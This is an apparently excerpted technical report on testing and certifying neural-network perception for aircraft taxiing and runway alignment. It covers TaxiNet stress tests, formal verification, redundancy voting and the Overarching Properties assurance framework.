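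Search results can also influence an approved product through a shared standard, as they did with ACAS X. Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the development team while the logic could still change, so the search helped improve and assess the common design before any manufacturer applied for certification. RTCA, the US standards body for avionics, accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and the published standard includes the decision logic as computer code. Manufacturers then show that their equipment meets the standard, and each aircraft installation needs its own approval. A company that trains its own network has no such shared design to rely on and would have to run the search and defend its simulator itself.

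## A camera-based taxiing network: from single images to a moving aircraft

The searches on ACAS X and the trajectory predictor varied a few quantities at each step, such as a pilot's turn rate or the position of a waypoint. A camera-based system takes in thousands of pixel values at once. The best-studied test case is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network for steering an aircraft on the ground. Pilots do all of this steering on commercial aircraft today (*Exploiting Structure-from-Motion for Robust Vision-Based Map Matching for Aircraft Surface Movement*, 2026). TaxiNet uses an image from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, the angle between its nose and the centreline. A conventional controller turns these two estimates into a steering command.

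### The public version

Boeing's network has 24 layers and takes colour pictures of 360 by 200 pixels. Researchers at Stanford trained a much smaller network for the same task and published their data. Their pictures come from the X-Plane 11 flight simulator and show runway 04 of Grant County International Airport from the wing of a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, which taxis at 5 metres per second. The runway-alignment design in the first section also uses this smaller network.

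In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) shrank each image before feeding it to the network so that the solver Marabou could analyse the network quickly.

1. Crop out the sky and the aircraft's nose.
2. Resize the picture to 128 by 256 pixels and convert it to grey.
3. Divide it into 128 boxes of 16 by 16 pixels, and replace each box with the average of its 16 brightest pixels. This gives a picture of 8 by 16 pixels.
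4. Add the same amount to every pixel, so that the average is 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

The third step keeps thin painted lines visible. If 16 of a box's 256 pixels are white paint at 1.0 and the rest are asphalt at 0.3, an ordinary average would be 0.34, hardly brighter than bare asphalt, but the average of the brightest 16 is 1.0. However, a reflection covering a sixteenth of the box has the same effect as a line.

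The fourth step helps with only some changes in the light. If every pixel gets darker by 0.1, adding a constant restores the picture exactly. But if dusk halves every value, a line at 0.9 on asphalt at 0.3 becomes 0.45 on 0.15, and adding a constant can't restore the contrast, which has dropped from 0.6 to 0.3.

The network itself has 32 neurons in three hidden layers.

### Loss by light condition

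In July 2026, the FAA published a report by Paul and colleagues with a notice that it is not FAA policy. The report gives results for five networks of this kind. Four were each trained on about 45,000 images from a single lighting condition, and the fifth was trained on all 179,327 images. Each test set has about 6,600 images. The table gives the loss, a squared error averaged over the test images.

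| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The three daytime conditions are almost interchangeable. A network trained only on afternoon images does as well under cloud as in the afternoon, but its loss at night is about 20 times higher. Night images are also harder in themselves, since even the network trained only on them has a loss of 21.6 at night. The combined network is weak at night, as the first section noted, but it still does better there than the night-only network, so it seems to have learned something useful about runways at night from the daytime images.

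The loss combines the squared errors of two outputs with different units. If it is simply their sum, with distance in metres and heading in degrees, then any of these networks would score about 15.7 at night:

- one that is always 4 metres wrong about distance and always right about heading;
- one that is always right about distance and 4 degrees wrong about heading;
- one that is 10 metres wrong about distance in roughly one picture in six, and otherwise perfect.

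The edge of the runway is 10 metres from the centreline, so the third network would sometimes place an aircraft that was in the middle at the edge. The sum also depends on the units. A heading error of 4 degrees adds 16 to the loss, but the same error in radians would add only 0.005, and training on that loss would reduce almost nothing except the distance error. A tester needs a separate error distribution for each output in each light condition, including the largest errors.

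### Disturbing the picture

Even a test set sorted by light condition contains only the pictures somebody took. An image stress test changes one of those pictures in a controlled way. The correct answer is usually easy to know, because the simulator recorded the aircraft's position and changing the picture doesn't alter that position.

| Change | Realistic cause | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixel noise | Camera electronics, especially in poor light | Same as before |
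| Blur | Vibration, or rain and dirt on the lens | Same, until the lines can no longer be made out; then the input filter should reject the picture |
| Shadow | A building or the aircraft's own wing | Same as before |
| Skid marks, puddles, paint spots | Ordinary wear and weather | Same as before |
| Camera turned slightly | A loose mount or a bending wing | Same as before, but the picture may not contain enough information to find it |
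| Worst pattern that a solver can find | Hardly any natural cause, perhaps an attacker | Same as before |

Random noise and blur take a few lines of code, which is probably why noise is so common in published tests. Shadows and skid marks are more realistic but take more work, because a shadow has to fall across the runway in the right perspective and then move correctly from one picture to the next. Testers should add these effects before the picture is shrunk. A thin skid mark on the original may disappear when the software picks out the brightest pixels, so a tester who darkens the 8-by-16 version directly could be testing a picture that no camera would produce.

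If the mount slips and turns the camera by 1 degree, the image looks almost the same as one from a correctly mounted camera on an aircraft whose nose is 1 degree off. The network can't distinguish the two, so the remedy has to come from outside it, such as a calibration check or a second camera.

Pass marks are hard to choose for any of these tests. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that TaxiNet should always keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline. This limit on the aircraft's position doesn't translate directly into a limit on the network's error for a single image.

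### A steady error and an alternating one

The equations in Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, show why. With p for the distance from the centreline, positive to the right, θ for the heading error and φ for the steering angle, the aircraft moves in each time step Δt according to

p(next) = p + v·Δt·sin θ
θ(next) = θ + (v/L)·Δt·tan φ

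where v is the speed, 5 metres per second, and L the distance between the front and back wheels, 5 metres. The controller steers by

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ,

using the network's estimates of p and θ. The example below takes angles in degrees and a step of one second.

Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, and the network estimates the heading perfectly but always places the aircraft 1 metre too far right. In the first second the controller steers by −0.74 × 1 = −0.74 degrees, so the nose turns 0.74 degrees left. In the next second the aircraft moves 5 × sin(0.74°), or 0.06 metres, to the left, and the controller steers by −0.74 + 0.44 × 0.74 = −0.41 degrees, which turns the nose to 1.15 degrees left. A second network is also wrong by 1 metre in every picture, but its error alternates between right and left.

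| Time | Always 1 m too far right | Alternately 1 m right and left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.00 m | 0.00 m |
| 2 s | −0.06 m | −0.06 m |
| 3 s | −0.17 m | −0.04 m |
| 4 s | −0.28 m | −0.08 m |
| 10 s | −0.84 m | −0.05 m |
| 20 s | −1.01 m | −0.02 m |

The steady error moves the aircraft about 1 metre to the left, where the network places it on the centreline. The alternating error never moves it more than about 8 centimetres. Yet both networks have the same mean squared distance error, 1, when scored on individual images.

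If the slipped camera adds a constant error of 1 degree to the heading estimate, the same equations show that the aircraft settles where 0.74p = −0.44, which is 0.6 metres off the centreline. With this steering law, a slip of about 2.5 degrees would put the aircraft at Boeing's limit of 1.5 metres.

*SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for checking networks by sampling, tested the effect of adding fresh random noise to every pixel of each shrunken picture. The aircraft started 5 metres off the centreline with its nose 10 degrees off. To pass, it had to have at least a 90 per cent likelihood of being within 1 metre of the centreline after 100 metres of taxiing. From 381 samples, *SAVER* concluded that it would fail. The noise may simply have been too strong. Noise that is fresh in every picture resembles the alternating error, but it can also shift a network's estimate consistently to one side, in which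 case the errors no longer cancel.

### Searching for the smallest harmful disturbance

Julian and colleagues first ran 100 ordinary simulations under each of four cloud conditions, set between 9 am and 3 pm. The aircraft started up to 5 metres off the centreline and up to 20 degrees off the heading. After 20 seconds it was 0.29 metres from the centreline on average and 1.02 metres at worst. They then used adaptive stress testing to search for sequences of disturbed images that would take the aircraft more than 10 metres from the centreline within 200 metres.

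Choosing a separate change for each of the 128 pixels, once a second, would have given the search far too many options, so it chose only a size, δ, and a direction in which to push the rudder command. Marabou then found the pattern of pixel changes, none larger than δ, that would move the command most in that direction. It did this by repeatedly checking whether any such pattern could change the command by more than a given amount, and narrowing that amount down.

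The next table gives results for a search limited to the strongest push in each direction, left or right.

| Pixel change δ | Aircraft left the taxiway | Pictures needed | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | No | | |
| 0.027 | No | | |
| 0.028 | Yes | 26 | −125.8 |
| 0.035 | Yes | 21 | −147.9 |
| 0.040 | Yes | 11 | −98.1 |

A change of 0.028 is about 7 steps on the usual scale of 255 grey levels, which a person would barely notice. At 0.040, pushing left every time was enough. At 0.035 it wasn't, but the search found that turning the aircraft right and then sharply left made it cross the centreline at enough of an angle to leave on the far side. When the search could also use weaker disturbances, it made the aircraft swing back and forth.

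These failures are hard to interpret as risks. The likelihood formula assumes that disturbances follow a normal distribution, and the published figures imply a standard deviation of 0.01. A disturbance of 0.028 is therefore 2.8 standard deviations from zero, and the failure needs 26 of them in a row, which the formula treats as independent. As with the persistent sensor errors in the previous section, a lasting cause such as a worn edge line could make such a run far more likely than the formula suggests. But the formula also makes the failures look much too likely, because it depends only on the size of a disturbance and not on how precisely its pattern has to fit the picture. When the researchers replaced Marabou with the best of 5,000 random patterns for each picture, at a disturbance size of 0.035, the aircraft never went more than 5 metres from the centreline.

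Inspecting the images gave a more useful result. The disturbances darkened the taxiway's edge lines until they were hard to see, and the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. Julian and colleagues replayed the disturbances from other starting points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the edge when it crossed in a gap but stayed on the taxiway when it crossed elsewhere. A tester can recreate these conditions realistically by putting rubber marks over the edge lines and having the aircraft cross between dashes. Julian and colleagues left skid marks, puddles and a second camera on the left wing to future work.

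### Replacing the camera with generated pictures

To prove that no failure exists, an analyst must describe every picture the camera might take, and *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to do this. Katz and colleagues instead used a network to generate the pictures when they analysed the controller from the stress-testing study.

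1. They collected 10,000 simulated pictures from a 200-metre stretch of the runway, with the aircraft up to 11 metres off the centreline and 30 degrees off the heading.
2. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on them. A GAN consists of a generator, which produces pictures, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. This generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two extra numbers that account for other differences between pictures, such as where the centreline dashes fall.
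3. They trained a simpler network to imitate the generator and connected its output to the input of the taxiing network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128.
4. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, each about 0.17 metres by 0.47 degrees. For each cell, a verification tool found the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated picture could cause.
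5. They used the equations of motion to follow the aircraft from cell to cell, as in the HorizontalCAS analysis.

The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway unless it starts near the edge and points away from the centre. If it starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error of less than 10 degrees, it reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

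The proof is compatible with the stress tests, in which the aircraft left the taxiway, because it covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and the generator learned from undisturbed ones. Katz and colleagues therefore measured how far each training picture is from the nearest generated one. On their scale, changing one pixel from black to white is a distance of 1. Changing all 128 pixels by 0.028 is a distance of only 0.32, yet it was enough to steer the aircraft off the taxiway. So a generated picture can be very close to a real one by this measure and still differ in a way that affects the network's output.

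The measure did detect a cruder problem in an alternative generator, which had learned to produce only views between the centreline dashes and had clearly larger distances. Katz and colleagues also had to exclude the outer fifth of the range of the two extra inputs because the pictures there contained odd artefacts.

Later researchers have worked on both the proof and the images. Analysing the aircraft's motion one step at a time overestimates where it can go, because each step starts from whole cells, including combinations of position and heading that the aircraft could not have reached. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) analyses two steps together. With cells twice as wide and twice as high as before, this method proved the taxiing aircraft safe at 3 seconds, which the one-step methods could not do.

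Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, object that a GAN's extra inputs have no direct physical meaning, so it is unclear which conditions a proof over their whole range covers. Their generator instead takes physical quantities such as the lighting. It reproduced unseen pictures of the taxiing scene and a car-braking scene more faithfully than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters. The analysis lets the lighting change freely from one step to the next, so a proof covers both steady and alternating errors. But the method may fail to prove a safe system safe, because the analysis includes flickering light that no aircraft would meet. Akinwande and colleagues have so far run the full verification only on the braking scene, where it settled over 80 per cent of the possible starting states with colour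 pictures.

### Replacing the camera with a table of mistakes

Boeing's own network is much harder to analyse in this way because of its size. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, left out both the camera and the network and kept only a record of how often the network is wrong. They sorted distance into five classes and heading into three, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 pictures from Boeing, and counted the results in a confusion matrix, a table of actual against estimated classes. This is the one for heading:

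| Actual heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 pictures) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages serve as the probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. At each step the model draws an estimate from the tables, applies the controller's rule and moves the aircraft. A program called PRISM then computes the probability that the aircraft ends up more than 8 metres from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off the heading.

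Readers can work out the first step by hand from the published model. An aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight ahead should continue straight. Multiplying the probabilities for distance and heading gives a 61 per cent chance of this, a 27 per cent chance of a right turn and a 12 per cent chance of a left turn. After a right turn, the aircraft in the model is right of the centreline and pointing right. It then has a 3.7 per cent chance of turning right again, which in the model means exceeding 35 degrees. The aircraft therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of turning too far within two steps.

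A real aircraft is very unlikely to turn that far after two bad estimates. In the worked example above, an error of 1 metre turned the nose by less than a degree in the first second. The model's coarse classes exaggerate each mistake, so its probabilities are better for comparing two versions of a system than for estimating how often an aircraft would leave a taxiway.

Păsăreanu and colleagues made such a comparison by adding a run-time guard. They used other pictures to derive rules describing which of the network's internal values accompanied large errors, and the guard rejected any picture that matched a rule. It rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 pictures. On the rest, the average distance error fell from 1.19 to 1.07 metres and the average heading error from 7.9 to 6.4 degrees. The computed probability of failure also fell. After a rejection the system takes another picture, and in the published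 model it gives up after ten rejections in a row. If each picture has an independent 17.9 per cent chance of rejection, the probability of ten in a row is about 3 in 100 million.

The weak point of both calculations is that they assume independence. The chain draws a new mistake at every step, much like the harmless alternating error. But a low sun could cause the same mistake for minutes, and the guard might then reject every retry too. Păsăreanu and colleagues say they assume a fixed distribution of pictures and independent samples, and describe relaxing these assumptions as a challenge for future work.

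In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) took up part of that challenge by splitting Boeing's pictures into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91 per cent of the bright pictures but only 54 per cent of the dark ones. Watson and colleagues then built a separate chain for each set and computed the worst-case probability of failure over 40 steps for an aircraft with at least a 90 per cent chance of starting centred and straight.

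| Light | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Pooled pictures | 0.307 |

The pooled model lets the light change at random at every step. It makes the system look ten times worse than it is in good light and just over half as bad as it is in the dark.

The direction of the mistakes may explain part of the difference. In the confusion matrix excerpts printed by Watson and colleagues, when the aircraft was centred and straight in good light, TaxiNet placed it on the centreline but pointing left in 44 pictures and pointing right in 30. In the dark, the counts were 621 and 14. Mistakes in good light are rare and go both ways, but nearly all those in the dark make the controller turn the same way, and they would continue for as long as it stayed dark.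 The split into bright and dark captures this, but the model still treats mistakes within each condition as independent, so it doesn't account for a shadow that lasts for ten pictures.

Researchers have also recreated the taxiing task without Boeing's images. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a Turtlebot4, a small wheeled robot with a colour camera, which follows a taxiway in a different simulator. This tests whether a method works on a second set of images, but both the robot and the taxiway are simulated. In 2020, Julian and colleagues had suggested taxiing a real aircraft to check how well X-Plane's images match those from a wing camera.

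## A runway-alignment system: tracing network errors to aircraft-level failures

An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second has some time to recover from a bad steering command, but just after touchdown it may be moving ten times as fast. Paul and colleagues put the small public taxiing network into the hypothetical runway-alignment system from the first section, which is meant for use just after touchdown. They suggest such a system could one day serve as a backup if the pilots lose consciousness, as happened on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005.

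This research by General Electric engineers was sponsored by the FAA but does not represent FAA policy. The engineers assumed DAL A to make the example a demanding test of their method of arguing for safety. Almost all of their study is analysis on paper, including the architecture, failure conditions, requirements and safety arguments. They measured only the losses of five networks on simulated images from a camera on the right wing. Paul and colleagues report no tests of an input filter, of three channels running together, or of the flight management system (FMS) and autopilot. The stress tests below follow from their design, but the engineers did not run them, and the error rates in the examples are invented.

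### From a distorted picture to the edge of the runway

The safety analysis considers two types of failure, in which a function either stops or gives wrong results that nothing detects. Each type propagates up through the system along its own path.

| Level | The function stops | The function misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Network and input filter | Out-of-distribution input: the filter rejects the picture and the network produces no output | Robustness failure: the network computes wrong values from a slightly distorted picture |
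| The three perception subsystems | Loss of lateral correction data from all three | Hazardously misleading correction data from the combined set |
| Runway-alignment system | Loss of lateral steering | Incorrect lateral steering |

For out-of-distribution input, Paul and colleagues have changes over time in mind, such as a sensor update, a recalibration or a new processor.

The same cause can lead down either path. Suppose a maintenance crew replaces all three cameras with a newer model that has stronger contrast. If the filters detect the difference, they reject every picture, the FMS has no position and the aircraft loses its steering. If they don't, the networks may compute similar wrong offsets and the FMS will steer by them. The published analysis puts out-of-distribution input only on the first path, which is right only if the filters work, so a tester should follow both.

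*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) extends the analysis to the accident itself, for a similar aircraft. The aircraft is taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in low visibility. Either a controller malfunction or hidden centreline markings can make it exceed its permitted offset, and it may run off the side of the runway. Hidden markings are the more worrying cause because they would affect all three cameras.

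Paul and colleagues' formal record classifies every condition in the table as catastrophic, including the two at network level, even though two other channels should remain when one network fails. This classification makes sense if all three channels run the same network, because a fault left by training would then be present in all three. The published requirements do not specify that the networks must differ.

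### Four requirements and their gaps

The requirements are short enough to set out in full, with the check that each one implies.

| Applies to | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Perception subsystem | Compute the angle between the aircraft's centreline and the runway's during approach and landing | Compare the unit's output with the known angle |
| Network | Compute the same angle when it receives a filtered image | Compare the network's output with labelled images |
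| Training data | Include augmentation (artificially altered examples) for all known, non-adversarial variations that can affect the output | Inspect the training data |
| FMS | Announce a failure when all three inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles | Feed in conflicting inputs |

None of the four requirements covers computing the distance from the centreline, although the network outputs it and the FMS needs it. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) describes an aircraft as aligned when it is parallel to the centreline and its offset stays within a threshold. An aircraft that is parallel but 8 metres to one side meets the first condition and fails the second. A tester working only from the four requirements would never check the network's distance output.

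The requirements also do not specify an accuracy or a deadline. Taken literally, they apply from the start of the approach, when the aircraft is still in the air, but all the training pictures come from an aircraft on the ground. Developers can satisfy the requirement on training data and still end up with a network that fails on tilted pictures, so inspecting the data cannot replace a robustness test of the trained network. Paul and colleagues call the training-data requirement notional and leave its quality outside their scope.

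Engineers can calculate the missing numbers from the permitted offset. Suppose the aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the centreline and they reserve 1 metre for wind and imperfect steering. With the taxiing controller from the previous section, a steady distance error moves the aircraft by the same distance, and each degree of steady heading error moves it another 0.6 metres. Limiting these errors to 2 metres and 3 degrees would keep their combined effect to 2 + 1.8 = 3.8 metres, within the remaining 4 metres. A faster aircraft with a different controller would need its own calculation.

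### Stress tests at the interfaces

A frozen camera image is a good first test of the link between camera and network, because the network's output stays plausible. Suppose a clock shared by all three cameras stops when the aircraft is 1 metre right of the centreline and pointing straight ahead. The taxiing controller would hold the steering at 0.74 degrees left. At 5 metres per second, the aircraft would be about 2 metres left of the centreline after 10 seconds and more than 11 metres left after 20. The three channels would agree throughout, so the FMS would report nothing.

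Freezing one channel is a milder test, because the other two outvote it once the aircraft has moved. Freezing two at the same instant is harsher, because their outputs match and outvote the live channel. A frame counter would reveal a camera that has stopped sending images, so the tester should also repeat an old image while the counter keeps running.

A delay in one channel shows up when the aircraft is moving sideways relative to the centreline, but not when it is running straight along it. An aircraft travelling at 60 metres per second with its nose 3 degrees off the centreline moves sideways at 3.1 metres per second, so a channel that lags the others by half a second will differ from them by about 1.6 metres.

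The useful inputs for testing disagreement between channels are those that probe the wording of the FMS requirement. In this table the aircraft is on the centreline, and the FMS treats readings within 1 metre of each other as agreeing.

| Distance readings (metres) | Duration | Result under the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 8 | Ten cycles | The FMS announces a failure |
| 0, 4, 8, with one cycle of agreement after every nine | Whole landing | No announcement, though the data are bad 90 per cent of the time |
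| 0, 0.9, 1.8 | Ten cycles | Unclear: the first and second agree, and so do the second and third, but not the first and third |
| 0, 8, 8 | Whole landing | No announcement, because two channels agree, and the FMS may steer by the wrong pair |

The FMS can count disagreements over a longer window to catch the second case. It can't detect the fourth from these inputs alone.

None of the four requirements covers a validity flag, so a tester would first have to get the flag's behaviour specified. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a wingman aircraft that has to keep clear of its leader, gives an example to follow. It requires the leader to check its own acceleration data and mark bad values as invalid before sending them. The wingman must then check the data itself and follow a contingency plan if the values are out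 of bounds.

Engineers can test such an arrangement with three faults: a flag stuck at "valid" while the filter is rejecting pictures, a flag stuck at "invalid" while the data are good, and a flag that arrives one cycle after its data. In the first case, the FMS might receive a distance of zero just after a reading of 3 metres. If a cycle lasts a tenth of a second, the drifting aircraft can move only 0.3 metres in that time, so a plausibility check should reject the jump. But the check would accept a false zero if the last good reading was 0.2 metres.

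Handing control to the pilot adds human reaction time. Paul and colleagues consider two versions of the system, one that a person can override and one with nobody to intervene. In the first version, conflicting data might leave the aircraft drifting at 3.1 metres per second. Ten cycles of a tenth of a second delay the announcement by 1 second. If the pilot takes another 2 seconds to react, the aircraft is by then 9.4 metres off the centreline, and the runway edge is at 10 metres in the taxiing scene. The aircraft probably still leaves the runway, even though the FMS has met its requirement exactly. At one cycle per second, the rate at which the training pictures were taken, the aircraft would reach the edge in about three seconds, long before any announcement.

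A simulator trial could measure how long real crews take to respond to an announcement, including in fog, when they can't easily see which way the aircraft is drifting. The trial should also include false announcements, because a pilot who takes over from a system that is working correctly may steer worse than the system would have. In the version without a pilot, an announcement has no effect unless another system acts on it. Paul and colleagues expect the FMS to take appropriate action, but the written requirement doesn't cover what happens after the announcement.

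### Three channels and a vote

A perception subsystem can't detect its own errors, because it has learned only what its training data contained. Paul and colleagues therefore use three subsystems, and the FMS compares their outputs. They describe redundancy as one simple option among several and don't specify a voting rule. A common rule is two out of three, in which the FMS follows any two subsystems that agree.

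Suppose each channel gives a badly wrong answer for one picture in a thousand. If the errors are independent, a given pair of channels is wrong on the same picture one time in a million. There are three pairs, so two wrong channels outvote the correct one about three times in a million, assuming their wrong answers match. If one channel errs left and the other right, all three disagree.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's errors have a cause that affects all three at once. All three are then wrong together in 0.1 × 0.001 of pictures, or 1 in 10,000. The remaining independent errors add only about 2 in a million. For an error rate p and a common share β, the chance that the vote goes wrong is roughly

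βp + 3[(1 − β)p]².

| Common share of errors | Wrong votes per million pictures |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| 1 per cent | 13 |
| 10 per cent | 102 |
| All | 1,000 |

With a common share of 10 per cent, three channels are only about ten times better than one. Even a common share of 1 per cent makes wrong votes four times as frequent as independent errors would.

Networks trained the same way can fail together for many reasons. If they learned from the same pictures of one simulated runway, none of them has seen a different kind of edge line. The step that keeps the brightest pixels in each box would lead all three networks to mistake the same wet reflection for paint. The cameras also view the same runway in the same light, so mounting them in different places helps when mud covers one lens but not at dusk, when the light is poor for all of them.

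Errors can also coincide without any shared fault in a particular picture. Suppose each channel errs in 0.0001 of daytime pictures and 0.0091 of night pictures, and a tenth of landings happen at night. The average error rate is still 0.001. At night, two or more channels are wrong about 247 times in a million, even if their errors are independent. Over all landings, this happens about 25 times in a million, eight times the figure calculated from the average error rate. The public network is prone to this problem because its loss at night is at least four times its loss in any daytime condition.

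A tester can measure the common share by giving the three channels pictures of the same moment. Among 100,000 such sets, a 10 per cent common share would produce about ten triple errors, whereas independent errors would almost certainly produce none. The sets should come from many separate landings, because successive pictures from one landing share most causes of error. The public data can't be used for this test because they contain only the right-wing view. A simulator could generate the other two views, but any mistake in how it draws a wet runway would appear in all three.

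Different training data and network designs should reduce the share of errors that the channels have in common, though nobody can assume by how much. A source that does not use images would help more with worn runway paint. The FMS in the functional design combines the camera results with information from other sensors, so it could use such a source, but the disagreement requirement covers only the three camera channels.

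### What the input filter costs

A stricter input filter lets fewer misleading answers through but also rejects more good pictures. The next table uses the same error rate of 0.001, or 100 misleading answers in 100,000 pictures, and assumes that the channels are independent.

| Filter | Misleading answers passed, per 100,000 | Good pictures rejected, per 100,000 | Two or more channels mislead, per million | All three channels rejected, per million |
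|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Lenient | 40 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| Strict | 5 | 5,000 | 0.008 | 132 |

The strict filter makes wrong votes 400 times rarer than no filter, but it leaves the FMS with no position in 132 cases per million. One missing picture may be harmless if the FMS can hold its course for a moment. Fog would be worse, because it could make all three filters reject many pictures in a row. An aircraft with its nose 3 degrees off would then have about 3 seconds before it reached an edge 10 metres away.

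Rejecting channels also weakens the vote, because if two are rejected and the FMS follows the only one left, a single misleading answer is enough to steer the aircraft wrongly. With the strict filter, this happens about 0.4 times in a million, about 50 times as often as two misleading channels. Refusing to follow a lone channel would prevent this but make loss of steering more common. Testers therefore have to test the filter and the voting rule together, with one, two and three channels missing.

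The filter may also receive too little information to identify unsuitable pictures. In the published design, the camera unit processes each picture before sending it to the perception subsystem, and the last step gives every picture the same average brightness. A filter placed after that step can't use the average to detect that a scene is too dark, although it may still detect poor contrast. The tester should darken raw pictures in stages and record the size of the network's error and how often the filter rejects the picture at each stage. The dangerous stages are those where the error has grown but the filter still accepts the picture.

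### Intent, Correctness and Innocuity

Paul and colleagues turn to the Overarching Properties because DO-178C is unsuited to neural networks and the draft standard cannot be used for DAL A. Holloway (2019) set out these three properties for NASA in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*. The applicant argues that the system has all three and supports each premise of the argument with evidence. The FAA and NASA are considering this approach as a basis for an alternative means of compliance. The conventional parts of the aircraft, such as the FMS, would still follow existing standards.

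| Property | Claim | Main premises for a learned component | Where tests enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written requirements correctly and completely express what the stakeholders want | The requirements are verifiable; the development data suit the operating conditions and contain no malicious or wrong samples | Finding unsafe behaviour that no requirement forbids |
| Correctness | The product meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions | Developers have trained the model properly; separate qualification data represent the operating conditions; the model and its installed version pass | Accuracy and robustness tests on the qualification data, repeated on the target hardware |
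| Innocuity | Any part that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable impact | The safety assessment has identified every failure condition, and some requirement mitigates each one | Searching for failure conditions that the assessment missed |

The missing distance requirement is a failure of Intent, because the network could pass every test of the angle and still not do what an operator needs. Tests alone rarely establish Intent, but a closed-loop simulation can expose a missing requirement when the aircraft runs off the side of the runway despite meeting all its requirements.

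For Correctness, Paul and colleagues would keep the qualification data from the developers and the development data from the people who qualify the software. Otherwise a network might do well only on the images used to approve it. They would test the network after training and optimisation, and again on the target processor or a suitable substitute. Their published losses would probably not count as qualification evidence, because the test images come from the same collection that the network's creators used to design and evaluate it.

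Innocuity is the hardest property to show, because nobody can identify which parts of a network are unneeded. Paul and colleagues argue indirectly that if the assessment has found every harmful behaviour, and a requirement on the component or on the equipment after it deals with each one, then no part of the network can do unacceptable harm. They concede that it is hard to prove that the list of failure conditions is complete. Stress tests that find nothing new make the list's completeness more believable but can't prove it, and a single failure missing from the list would disprove it.

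The argument also relies on the FMS. Innocuity needs only a suitable FMS requirement to exist, and other engineers check separately that the FMS meets it. One team could test the network with pictures, and another could test the FMS with made-up numbers, without anyone connecting the two. The definition of the properties guards against this. Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* explains that a product must be correct when it works as part of the integrated system, or in an environment that represents it. The frozen-picture and validity-flag tests belong in the argument because of this condition.

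*Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier example of what the evidence might look like. It applies a first version of the argument to a network that monitors a flight recorder's backup battery, at DAL D. Reviewers would confirm most of the premises by reading documents. Tests would provide evidence under Correctness, as checks against the requirements and as robustness tests. At DAL D the paper leaves out two premises that a DAL A applicant would almost certainly need: that the development data contain no malicious samples, and that the developers built the model from the intended data.

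That example also had a problem with its data, which came from only four batteries. According to Daw and Holloway, the case for the part that estimates battery health could not fully show Intent or Correctness because the data were not representative enough, but it did establish Innocuity. This is surprising because, in the 2023 argument, Innocuity follows only if the component also meets the requirements that mitigate its failures, and meeting those requirements is part of Correctness.

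*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls the three properties too abstract to serve as a complete means of compliance until someone refines them. Daw and Holloway consider the abstraction a strength because it lets one framework cover very different technologies, and they cite case studies in which the framework exposed gaps. In one, *ML meets aerospace* (2024), Luettig, Akhiat and Daw applied the properties to a network that detects devices connected to avionics computers, and found several reasons to doubt their own argument. Finding such doubts is useful, but it does not tell an applicant how much evidence would remove them. Paul and colleagues set no thresholds in the runway example either, and leave the choice of methods and criteria to the engineers of each product.

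Several of their open questions concern numbers assumed in the tests above. They ask how to define an abnormal picture, which has to be settled before anyone can set the filter's strictness. They also ask how to check efficiently that a data set represents complex operating conditions, and how to detect a network's failures reliably in operation. Work on detection has begun. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) combines statistical analysis with run-time monitoring for an unmanned aircraft, and *Runtime Monitoring for AI-based Systems* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2025) studies monitors for runway detection.

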